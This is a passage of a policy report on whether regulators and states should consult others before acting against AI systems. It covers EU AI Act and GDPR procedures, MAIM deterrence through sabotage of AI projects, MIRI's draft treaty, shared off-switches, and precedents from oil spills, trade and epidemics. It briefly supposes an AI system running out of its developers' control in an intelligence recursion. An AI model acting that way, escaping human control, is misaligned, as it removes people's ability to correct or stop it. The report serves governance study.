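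|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 66 | A national data protection authority | No duty to consult other authorities | It informs the others without delay. The measure lasts three months at most. |
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | A national market surveillance authority | It gives the company a deadline of up to 15 working days to fix the problem | It informs the others without delay. They have three months to object. If anyone does, the Commission decides within six months of being informed. |
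| The same articles, for a practice the Act bans | The same authority | The same | The others have 30 days to object, and the Commission decides within 60. |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | It may hold a structured dialogue with the company | The article sets no time limit. |

Article 66 lets an authority that isn't the lead bypass the one-stop shop in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, but only on its own territory. If it thinks a permanent measure is urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an opinion or a binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks by a simple majority.

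Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 without using Article 66, which it would need now because OpenAI has an Irish base. The Garante could still block the service overnight, but it would have to tell the other authorities at once, and the block would end after three months unless a European decision replaced it. That is better than what happened in 2023, because the other authorities would have had the Garante's reasons immediately instead of an update a fortnight later. The three-month limit would not have affected the original block, which lasted only four weeks.

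The three-month limit doesn't protect DeepSeek because it has no lead authority for Italy to bypass. A company with no EU office can face a separate, open-ended ban from each national authority. This gives foreign developers a good reason to open an office there, which is probably healthy as long as they do it before they are in trouble.

The AI Act uses an approach from product safety law. A national authority that finds an AI system both risky and in breach of the Act first tells the company to fix it. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally restrict the system or take it off the national market. If the other countries don't object, they are treated as agreeing and have to take suitable measures of their own. This deals with fragmentation better than the GDPR does, because an uncontested national block extends to the rest of the EU.

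Consulting the company could be slow. EU product rules give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases, and the deadline for fixing the fault can be as long as three weeks. At 2,000 images an hour, Grok would have produced about a million more in that time. In a case like that, an authority can and should set a much shorter deadline.

These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Shortly before that, the EU amended the Act under a political deal described in DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the amendments entered into force on July 27. The Commission's original proposal did not change the time limits in Articles 79, 81 and 93. But the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Because an authority can't find a company in breach of a duty that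 doesn't apply yet, Article 79 will be of limited use for those systems until the duties take effect.

The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. A new Grok case should then fall under the shorter limits of 30 and 60 days. However, the Commission's proposal would have made the Commission the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as Grok and ChatGPT. Wherever that rule applies, a national authority can't use Article 79 against the chatbot and has to persuade the Commission to act, although it can still use the GDPR if personal data is involved.

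Article 93 gives the Commission its power over the general-purpose models themselves. Before using it, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission can skip it when a model poses an immediate danger. If it starts one out of caution, the company could keep improving its offer for months while the model stays on the market. The Commission can avoid this by setting an end date in its first letter and asking the company to restrict the dangerous feature while they talk.

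## Should a state consult before acting against another state's AI project?

A state should almost always consult a few allies before acting against another state's AI project. It has much less to guide it than a regulator that wants to block a chatbot. Its evidence comes mostly from spies and satellites, no court can make the project stop, and its strongest options could start a war. It should also tell the target what worries it and give it a chance to answer, though it doesn't have to reveal what it plans to do or when. None of the main proposals for this kind of intervention appears to require a state to consult allies or give the target a chance to answer before acting alone.

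### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rival powers will threaten to disable any AI project that comes close to giving one of them dominance over the world, and that these threats will keep any of them from achieving it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

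Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of the system, they may use it to invent weapons that overwhelm China's, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, the system threatens China along with everyone else. China would therefore rather disable the project than wait to find out which happens. It probably could, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and most developers have poor security. An American government that understood this would expect to lose the project before benefiting from it, so it would have little reason to rush. The same argument applies with the countries reversed.

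Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

They describe escalating responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They say the paper describes a standoff that is already forming and suggests ways to make it safer, and they deny that it advocates attacking anyone.

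Most of those suggestions involve communication. Rival powers should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They should agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could cause panic. They should use the leverage from the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they could build jointly controlled off-switches. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents added that the United States must make clear that any destabilising project by a rival will provoke retaliation.

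This is notification of a policy rather than consultation about a decision. Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe a step in which a state about to act against a particular project first shows its evidence to allies or asks the target for an explanation. A general threat lets the target know what it mustn't do, but it doesn't help the threatening state find out whether the target is doing it.

The omission matters because the unilateralist's curse fully applies under MAIM. A state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk.

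### Attacking by mistake

Several critics worry that states will act on bad information. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the policy research organisation RAND, warned that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. AI is hard to observe from outside, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. A sudden jump in AI ability could also catch a rival unprepared.

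Covert sabotage makes misunderstanding more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps conceal an attack. But it also means an ordinary failure can look like an attack. A government whose largest training run collapses during a crisis may blame its rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examined what MAIM would need to work as a deterrent. He thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, which might not give rivals time to respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague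 Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer these critics mainly by arguing that any race to superintelligence risks misperception and escalation, with or without MAIM. A government that sees a rival racing ahead will be frightened either way, they argue, and MAIM at least offers ways to reassure it, such as inspections and a clear escalation ladder.

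They also think a threat is useful against a rival that ignores it, because the rival has to spend money protecting its project and may avoid the riskiest methods, which are the most likely to provoke an attack. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. In their view, MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation, because states act before the danger arrives and the approach works even if the target never learns who attacked it.

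The main reply is partly right, since the fear would exist anyway. But it makes the case for MAIM depend on the calming measures, and without them MAIM is mostly a reason to attack early. These measures barely exist, apart from an incident channel between Washington and Beijing that is only weeks old.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss what the reply about speed implies for consultation. If a recursion takes months, a worried state has time to consult, and would rarely be justified in attacking without doing so. But if it takes days, Abecassis is right that a response could come too late, so states need inspectors in place long beforehand.

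Their account of communication is less convincing. They sensibly want states to clarify their intentions through continuing dialogue. They also say that if everything else fails, a state can escalate early to show a rival that it has crossed a line. But an anonymous attack is a terrible way to do that, because the target has to guess who attacked, what they objected to and whether another attack is coming. If it mistakes the sabotage for bad luck, it learns nothing. A state that wants its rival to change course has to identify itself and explain what the rival should change, and it could do both by phone before attacking.

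Some researchers would reduce the pressure to attack instead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Greater resilience is hard to reconcile with MAIM, under which AI projects must stay vulnerable and some kinds of protection count as provocation. But it would make consultation easier, because a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can take a week to ask questions about it.

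A state could also act on a theory that turns out to be wrong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a great deal of hype about how military AI could transform deterrence, and gives the MAIM argument as an example. If superintelligence arrives gradually, or several countries reach it together, a strike to prevent one country's dominance would be a response to a false alarm, even if the intelligence about its data centres were perfect. Consulting allies who don't share the theory can help catch this kind of mistake, which better satellites won't reveal.

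### What Article XII allows

MAIM describes what states might do without any agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has tried to write rules for such action. One version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft bans the development of superintelligence and limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.

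Its *Article XII* lets a party to the treaty take what it calls Protective Actions against a state or other actor that breaks these rules, even one that never signed the treaty. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The party needs credible evidence that someone is doing, or is about to do, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence.
2. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", it tries other measures first, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
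3. It may then use cyber operations, seize chips or take military action, if this is necessary and proportionate. It has to limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime.
4. When it begins, or as soon as security permits, it publishes a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the target, sets the conditions for stopping and promises to stop once the target meets them.
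5. It stops when the treaty's agency certifies that the activity has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or when the party itself decides that the threat has abated.
6. The treaty's Executive Council then reviews whether the action complied with the article, and reports to the full membership.

Article XII doesn't require a state to consult anyone before it uses force. The closest it comes is the appeal to the Security Council, but that is only one of the examples in step 2, so a state could impose a few visa bans instead and then attack. The treaty also commits its parties to a process for resolving disputes, partly to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII doesn't require a state to start that process before acting.

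The emergency exception is very broad because almost any fear about superintelligence seems time-sensitive to the people who have it, and the acting state judges for itself whether the exception applies. The public statement is a form of notification that would help the target and everyone else understand an attack, but it comes too late to correct a mistake.

Another clause makes such mistakes more likely by treating any unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limit for training is 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. So a state could meet the evidence test by showing that someone had carried out a training run that was ordinary in 2025.

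This clause makes sense because nobody knows which training run would produce a dangerous system, and a count of operations is much easier to check than a rival's intentions. But knowing from the count that a country has broken the treaty isn't enough to decide whether another country should bomb it. A company operating there may have hidden the run from the government, which might shut the project down itself if someone told it.

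The draft also asks parties not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions or treat them as provocation. That is a lot to expect of a country that has just lost a data centre, particularly if nobody asked it for an explanation first.

The later version, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, is similar. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states may use force only in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, they must explain their reasons publicly, and an Executive Council reviews cyber and military actions. The summary mentions no duty to consult beforehand, but it describes a dispute process in which a signatory has five days to answer an inquiry.

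The agreement could easily turn those five days into a consultation period. It would only have to require a state to send an inquiry before using force, unless the state can show that it couldn't wait for the answer. The state could prepare its operation in the meantime, so it would lose little time. MIRI also expects the United States and China to build up to the agreement in stages, and in one of the early stages they would notify each other of major training runs before they begin. That would remove some surprises that might lead a state to consider attacking.

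### Who reviews an attack by a superpower

The two versions have very different councils.

| | The book's draft | The November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first, possibly with others later |
| How it decides | By majority on most matters, with one vote each | By unanimity |
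| Review of an attack by the United States or China | The other members can outvote it | The council can't rule against it without its agreement |

Scher and colleagues defend the small council on practical grounds. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and a small council can respond quickly. They have a point, since neither country is likely to let a majority of fifteen decide how it responds to a threat to its survival.

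But a council of two can't review its own members. If the United States attacked a project in a third country, the council could call the attack unjustified only if the United States agreed. If the United States attacked a project in China, the only reviewers would be the attacker and the victim. The agreement's technical body couldn't review the attack instead, because council members can veto its decisions, and the summary doesn't include any other reviewer. The council is also supposed to arbitrate disputes neutrally, which it can't do when the dispute is between its two members.

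The book's council handles this better because the permanent members have no veto on it, so a majority could find against the United States even if Britain and France supported it. A superpower might ignore the finding, but the countries whose help it needs to enforce the rest of the treaty would see it do so. The council still has one flaw, because the article setting it up doesn't stop a member from voting on its own action.

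Limiting talks before an attack to two governments makes sense, because Washington and Beijing could clear up a misunderstanding in one conversation, whereas a discussion among fifteen governments would probably leak. Reviewing an attack afterwards doesn't need to be quick. The November version could therefore keep its council of two for urgent contact and leave the review to a panel of countries that neither carried out the attack nor suffered it.

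### A shared off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal from 2026, would give more countries a say before anyone uses force. It would concentrate most of the world's frontier AI chips in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to advanced models and then to chips. The members would also share a remote off-switch. The proposal suggests that about 30% of them could trigger it, but this figure is illustrative and the threshold could be more than half. In extreme cases, a single state could still physically attack a site without a vote and outside the organisation.

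The switch works as a consent rule with a low threshold. In an organisation of twenty countries, a worried government would have to persuade five others. A large bloc couldn't protect a dangerous project by refusing to act, and small countries would have a say in a decision that MAIM leaves to the countries with the best hackers and missiles. A false alarm would also do limited damage, because the members could switch the chips back on.

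The proposal still allows a state to attack alone because the switch might fail. A state could leave the organisation and take its chips with it, or find a way to disable the switch. Someone could also gain control of the organisation, which would then be the most powerful AI developer in the world. An attack that doesn't depend on the organisation's equipment or votes is a check on all of these risks.

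If states may still attack alone, they can bypass the vote. Suppose France wants to stop a project and asks the other nineteen members, but just three agree. If France attacks anyway, the vote was only advice. The countries that can attack alone are the powerful ones, so the rule would in practice bind only the weak. It would also bring back the unilateralist's curse, in which one member's mistake is enough to cause an attack. In a group of ten where each member independently has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe project, the chance that three or more do so is about 7%. But if three of the ten can attack alone, the chance that at least one of those three raises a false alarm is about 27%.

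Fear of a unilateral attack could also weaken the switch physically, because a state that expects one may scatter its chips or move them underground, where inspectors can't count them and the switch may not reach them. The proposal would put the sites in remote places to limit casualties, but this may also make other states more willing to consider an attack.

The proposal would keep the thresholds for such attacks vague, so that rivals stay cautious and no state has to attack just to keep its word. But then nobody could say afterwards whether an attack had broken the rules.

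Keeping both is probably still right, as long as the order is fixed. A state that wants a project stopped should first show the other members its evidence and ask them to use the switch. It could skip this step only if the switch had failed, someone had captured the organisation or there was no time for a vote, and it would have to state publicly which of these applied. If the members had seen the evidence and voted no, the state would normally have a strong reason to reconsider, but a much weaker one if it had grounds to believe that the organisation was controlling the votes. The proposal's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm, and the evidence is also inconclusive.

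### The law that applies now

None of these agreements is in force, so a state that wanted to act today would have to rely on general international law, which has different rules for the use of force and for measures short of force.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It requires a state that uses this right to report immediately to the Security Council, but not to consult anyone first.

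Training an AI model isn't an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

The book's Article XII relies on Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that a state pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be committing an act of war. They expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean. That may happen, but a government that attacked a data centre this year would struggle to justify the attack legally.

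A treaty could fix only part of this. The book's version states that Protective Actions meeting its conditions don't count as aggression, though its drafters admit they aren't well versed in international law. A treaty can't take away the rights of a country that hasn't signed it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty. The declaration would have more weight between signatories, since they could argue that each had consented in advance to action on its own territory.

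A state might justify lesser steps, such as many cyber operations, as countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but that the law permits in order to make the other state stop its own breach. The main statement of the rules is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law. They don't allow countermeasures to involve force.

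Under Article 52, before an injured state takes countermeasures, it must call on the other state to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take them and offer to negotiate. If the matter is urgent, the injured state may skip the notice and the offer and take the countermeasures necessary to preserve its rights, but the text doesn't excuse it from the initial call.

Governments disagree about how the duty to give notice applies to secret operations. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion isn't always obliged to give notice, because doing so could expose sensitive capabilities. If other governments take Britain's view, the duty will be weakest for the kind of action that MAIM's proponents consider most likely.

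A bigger obstacle is that a state can take countermeasures only in response to a breach, and no treaty currently forbids countries from building superintelligence. A state could still refuse to sell chips to a rival, which often breaks no obligation and so needs no notice. But to sabotage a training run lawfully, it would have to identify an obligation its rival had broken. Either of MIRI's agreements would create such an obligation for the countries that joined.

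International law requires a state to communicate more before a mild step than before an attack. This makes sense in the situation Article 51 was written for, in which an invasion has already begun and there is nothing left to discuss. It makes much less sense for a training run that will take another three months, since there is still time to talk.

### Consulting allies

An ally may know that a building suspected of housing an AI project is a weather-forecasting centre, because it has its own spies and satellites, and often companies that do business with the target state. But the ally's view adds little if it is based on intelligence from the state consulting it, or if the ally has already heard of a plan to destroy the building.

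Some actions don't work without allies. According to MIRI, most AI chips depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that wants to cut off a rival's chips therefore needs cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands. Allies may also suffer from the retaliation, for example if they host the bases used in an attack.

Support from others makes a state more willing to act. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that a coalition strengthens its members' confidence in success, which they may need before they commit resources. This helps if the danger is real, but encouragement from allies may also lead a government to act when it has good reasons to hesitate. Allies tend to share fears as well as intelligence, so the state should consult at least one country that is on decent terms with the target.

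The need for secrecy limits how many allies a state can consult, but it can still consult some. In most cases this need not delay action, because the state can consult them during the weeks it takes to prepare a serious cyber operation or military strike.

The allies don't need a veto over sanctions or other reversible steps. Before a physical strike, though, the acting state should want several of them to agree. If it can't persuade even its closest allies that bombing another country is necessary, it should treat that as a serious reason to reconsider.

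### Consulting the target

Consulting the target is riskier, but a state can ask about a danger without announcing an attack. It can say that it has seen signs of automated AI research at a certain site, regards this as a threat, and wants an explanation or an inspection by a set date. The target then learns that the state is worried, but not what it will do if the deadline passes.

Asking still warns the target, and it may also reveal that the asking state has a source inside the project. An example with invented numbers shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous project does 100 units of harm if nobody stops it. A surprise attack has an 80% chance of working, but this falls to 50% if the target has been warned.

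If the attack is a missile strike whose consequences cause a loss of 40 whether or not it works, striking at once leads to an average loss of 50. Asking first is better if there is at least a 23% chance that the conversation settles the matter, because the target either stops or shows that the project is safe. If the attack is sabotage whose consequences cause a loss of only 5, that chance has to be at least 50%.

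The case for asking therefore gets stronger as the action gets more violent. The example probably understates this, because a warning helps a developer less against a missile than against a hacker. The developer can tighten its computer security within days, but it can't move a data centre. It could still copy the model's weights to another site, so the deadline should be short.

The answer will often be hard to interpret. A refusal should make a state more suspicious, and it may justify the next step up the escalation ladder, but it isn't proof of hostile intent. The United States would probably refuse to let Chinese inspectors into a military data centre even if the computers inside were only planning supply routes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore seem too quick to think that if a rival fortifies its project and dismisses requests for transparency, other states will have ample confirmation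 of its belligerent intentions. A refusal is more informative if the rival was offered a neutral inspector, or an inspection that reveals only whether the site is breaking agreed limits, because such an offer removes the most innocent reason for refusing.

Whether to consult the rival government also depends on what the state fears. If it fears that the rival will use superintelligence to dominate others, the rival wants the project to succeed and has a strong reason to lie. If it fears that the rival has lost control of its own system, both governments want the system stopped. The rival can probably shut it down faster and more safely than an outside attacker could, so the worried state should contact the rival immediately, without waiting to finish consulting its own allies.

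The two situations may look alike from outside, and talking is one of the few ways to tell them apart. If Beijing is already trying to contain a runaway system when Washington calls, it can say so and ask for help. An American cyberattack at that moment might destroy the controls Chinese engineers are using.

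## How have duties to consult worked in emergencies outside AI?

Governments have duties to consult or notify each other in emergencies involving oil spills, imports, epidemics, nuclear weapons and failing banks. Each set of rules allows quick action, and governments have rarely let a duty to consult slow them down. They have cooperated best when they needed each other's help, or when acting alone would hurt them later. The evidence is incomplete, though, partly because nobody records when ministers don't consult.

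### Oil spills

On March 18, 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles with about 120,000 tons of crude oil on board. It flew the Liberian flag and lay on the high seas, where normally only a ship's flag state has authority over it. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) recounts that a British minister at first ruled out destroying the ship, and that Dutch experts hired by its owners insisted they could save it. On March 28, British forces attacked the wreck with petrol, rockets, napalm and 28 tonnes of bombs, about a quarter of which missed.

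According to Emanuelli's *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas*, France complained that the bombing had put more oil on its coast, 225 miles away. Britain's Chamber of Shipping called the bombing a very dangerous precedent. The British government claimed a right of self-protection, but knew the law was unclear and asked the UN's shipping agency to look into it.

Ten days was plenty of time to consult France and Liberia. Doing so might have helped, because the bombing was probably a poor plan. Rares says that almost all the oil had leaked by the day before the bombing, which left little to burn. The owners' lawyers, who were trying to avoid paying for the damage, claimed instead that the bombing had released most of the oil. If they were right, it made the spill worse.

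The result was the 1969 *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, which allows a coastal state to act against "grave and imminent danger" from oil after a shipping accident. Article III sets out what that state owes to others:

1. Before acting, it consults the other affected states, particularly the flag state.
2. It tells the owners and others with interests at stake what it proposes to do, and takes their views into account.
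3. It may also consult independent experts from a list kept by the shipping agency.
4. In "cases of extreme urgency" it may skip these steps, or break off consultations that have already begun.
5. Afterwards, it notifies the agency and everyone concerned of what it did.

Nobody can veto the measures, but they must be proportionate. To judge this, Article V requires the state to consider how likely and how bad the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they could do.

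The earlier model of waiting assumed that an early enough stop always works, so it left out the chance that a measure fails. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would do harm D. A measure against it has a chance q of preventing that harm if the danger is real, and does harm M either way. The measure is better than doing nothing only if qpD is greater than M. In the Torrey Canyon spill, p was 1 because the oil was already in the sea, but q was small. An order to switch off an AI model would also have a small q if the model's weights were already public.

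A state that goes too far has to pay compensation, and either side can demand conciliation and then arbitration. Under Article VI, the compensation covers only damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary, so a government that took a reasonable step without consulting anyone owes nothing.

Emanuelli, a law professor writing in 1976, expected threatened states to generally use the urgency exception. One reason was that the views other parties submit could count against the coastal state in a later dispute, since an arbitrator could read any written advice it had ignored. Emanuelli also doubted that the threat of compensation would restrain states, because the claimant has to prove that the measures were unreasonable, and what seemed reasonable during the accident can look different once the danger has passed.

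This was a prediction, and there seems to be no systematic count of how often states have consulted under Article III. The rules have at least lasted. The convention took effect in 1975, and a protocol later extended it to other harmful substances, according to the International Maritime Organization's summary, *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*.

### The tanker that Spain sent away

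On the afternoon of November 13, 2002, a large wave damaged the tanker Prestige off north-west Spain while it was carrying 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil. The ship began to lean and leak. The master asked for a place of refuge, meaning sheltered water where salvors could stabilise the ship or remove its cargo. The Spanish authorities instead ordered it out to sea, where it broke in two and sank on November 19. Much of the oil reached the Spanish coast, and some later reached France.

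The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Report of the investigation into the loss of the Bahamian registered tanker* (2004) criticises that decision. The Bahamas was the flag state, so its investigators had some interest in defending the ship and its crew, but they also interviewed Spanish officials and reported the Spanish arguments.

On the first night, Spain had good reason to hurry. The Prestige had no working engine and was drifting towards the coast, and several attempts to attach a towline failed. Spanish helicopters took off 24 of the 27 people on board within about two and a half hours, leaving the master, chief officer and chief engineer. By noon on November 14, a tug had the ship under control, 4.3 miles from land. The immediate danger of running aground had passed, and this was the time to find out how badly damaged the ship was, but the Spanish authorities had already decided to send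 it north-west.

The authorities did get some advice, but it was narrow. They asked an expert from the University of La Coruña whether another ship could take off the oil, and the expert said no. Smit, the salvage company, disagreed. The authorities also had information that the oil would solidify at about +3°C, so they concluded that much of it would harden if the ship sank in deep water. The true figure was closer to −3°C, and a call to someone who knew the cargo might have corrected the mistake. The government surveyor who went aboard had instructions to get the engine running and was not required to consider whether shelter was a better option.

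The people best placed to advise arrived too late to influence the decision. Smit's team reached La Coruña at 2:15pm on November 14 and asked for a helicopter within minutes. The Spanish authorities would not let them fly out until they signed a promise to take the ship more than 120 miles from Spain. They boarded at about 3am the next day, around the time a piece of the hull broke off, so they had to commit to this plan before they could examine the ship.

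Spanish officials said that the north-westerly course gave the damaged side of the Prestige some protection from the wind. The Bahamas Maritime Authority replied that the course took the ship into higher seas. Nobody can be sure that shelter would have saved the ship, and if it had broken up inside a bay, it could have done terrible damage there.

Spain relied on its own law for ships that threatened its coast, and the convention covers measures on the high seas, so the case isn't evidence that Spain broke Article III. It does show how an emergency can justify making the first decision without consultation, but not the next one. An urgency exception should end when the urgency does, so a regulator that has just contained an AI system should start consulting then, even if it was right not to consult during the emergency.

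Everyone can see an oil spill from a damaged tanker, and the owner usually wants to save the ship, but with a frontier AI model the parties may disagree about whether there is a danger at all. That disagreement makes other people's evidence more valuable, though it also means consultation takes longer.

### Import surges

A safeguard is a temporary restriction on imports, such as a higher tariff, that a country can impose when a surge in imports seriously injures its own producers or threatens to. The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains that a country normally has to investigate before imposing one.

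Article XIX of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires a country to give notice and consult the exporters' governments before restricting imports in an emergency. In critical circumstances, where delay would cause damage that is difficult to repair, the country may act provisionally and consult immediately afterwards. If the talks fail, it can keep its restriction, but the other governments can respond by withdrawing trade concessions of their own after 30 days' notice.

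The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards tightened this rule in 1995. A government must now have some evidence and notify other members before it takes a provisional measure, but it can still consult them just afterwards. Piérola-Castro (2022), in *Article 6, Provisional Measures*, lists the main requirements as critical circumstances, damage that would be irreparable if nobody acted, and a preliminary determination.

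A provisional measure can last at most 200 days while the government completes its investigation. If the investigation doesn't support it, importers get their money back. Countries have copied the limit into their own procedures. Saudi Arabia's General Authority of Foreign Trade, for example, tells producers that a temporary safeguard takes the form of a higher tariff for no more than 200 days.

The WTO's published totals count investigations and final measures, so they don't show what share of provisional safeguards governments later confirm. Until someone works that out from the individual notices, the best evidence comes from particular cases, including two from the European Union. In March 2002, the EU imposed provisional safeguards on 15 steel products after the United States raised steel tariffs and exporters seemed likely to send their steel to Europe instead. Six months later, the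 EU confirmed only seven. In July 2018, after another round of American tariffs, the EU again imposed provisional safeguards on steel. It replaced them with final ones the following February, shortly before the 200-day limit on provisional measures.

The time limit worked as intended in 2002, when the EU imposed restrictions after a quick assessment, then examined the evidence properly and dropped about half of them. In 2018 it used nearly all the time available, as one would expect of officials with a deadline. These are only two cases, and in both the same authority investigated its own measures, so they can't show that provisional measures are generally reviewed fairly.

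Outside pressure has also worked, though slowly. In March 2002, the United States imposed steel tariffs as final safeguards. WTO judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. President Bush lifted the tariffs that December, after 21 months.

More seriously, governments can avoid the procedure entirely. From the 1970s, importing countries often persuaded exporters to restrain themselves, as when Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States. These deals let importers avoid the consultations and compensation that Article XIX involved. The 1995 agreement banned such deals. But when the United States imposed new steel tariffs in 2018, it said they were national security measures, not safeguards, so it had no duty to consult under the safeguards rules. Several governments treated the tariffs as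 safeguards anyway and retaliated. A WTO panel rejected the security defence in December 2022, more than four years after the tariffs began, and the United States refused to accept the ruling.

Governments will be tempted to invoke security to avoid consulting others about AI too. Anthropic's models went offline in June under export controls, a national security power, and a state could claim that almost any action against a frontier model is a security matter. Even a rule with a carefully written urgency exception would then restrain nobody. To be useful, the rule would need to require a government invoking security to still give notice and reasons, even if only to a few people with clearances.

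The rest of the trade model also fits AI imperfectly. A customs office can refund a tariff, but nobody can give back the time an AI service was off. A 200-day measure may suit a steel mill, but a frontier model switched off for that long could be nearly obsolete before anyone decides whether it was dangerous.

### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 countries and set out how they should respond to the spread of disease. A government may go beyond the World Health Organization's advice, provided its extra measures protect health at least as well as that advice would, according to a WHO fact sheet on COVID-19 (2020). Lawyers disagree about what else Article 43 of the regulations requires. *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (Taylor and Yamin, 2020) starts from the premise that countries are exercising their sovereignty when they add such measures. *IHR Key Obligations and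 Rights for States Parties* (Resolve to Save Lives, 2026) lists a duty to restrict travel and trade no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well.

If a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, for instance by refusing entry to travellers or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours, the government must give the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of introducing it. Article 43 doesn't require the government to consult anyone beforehand, so the article needs no exception for urgent cases. Afterwards, the WHO may ask the government to reconsider, and an affected country may ask for talks. The government is also supposed to review the measure within three months. It faces no penalty if it does none of this.

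Many governments didn't report their COVID-19 travel restrictions to the WHO, as the International Health Regulations required. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and recommended against travel restrictions. By February 7, it had identified 72 countries that had introduced them, but only 23 had officially reported doing so. Global health lawyers writing in The Lancet that month called the failure to report a further violation of the Regulations.

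That figure makes compliance look slightly worse than it was. The WHO compiled the list of 72 partly from media reports, and some of the measures may have been too minor to require a report or less than 48 hours old. Governments also had a new disease to deal with. Still, they only had to email an explanation, and two-thirds of them hadn't. So making a duty easy to meet isn't enough to get people to comply.

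This may be partly because the WHO had already advised against travel bans. A government that reported one was admitting that it had ignored the advice, and had to justify itself to the organisation that gave it. Emanuelli had described the same disincentive in oil spills, where consulting others gives them evidence they can use later. The WHO's advice was also debatable, since later research suggested that some early restrictions slowed the virus's spread between countries. Governments will probably file few reports when the duty to report is attached to advice they distrust.

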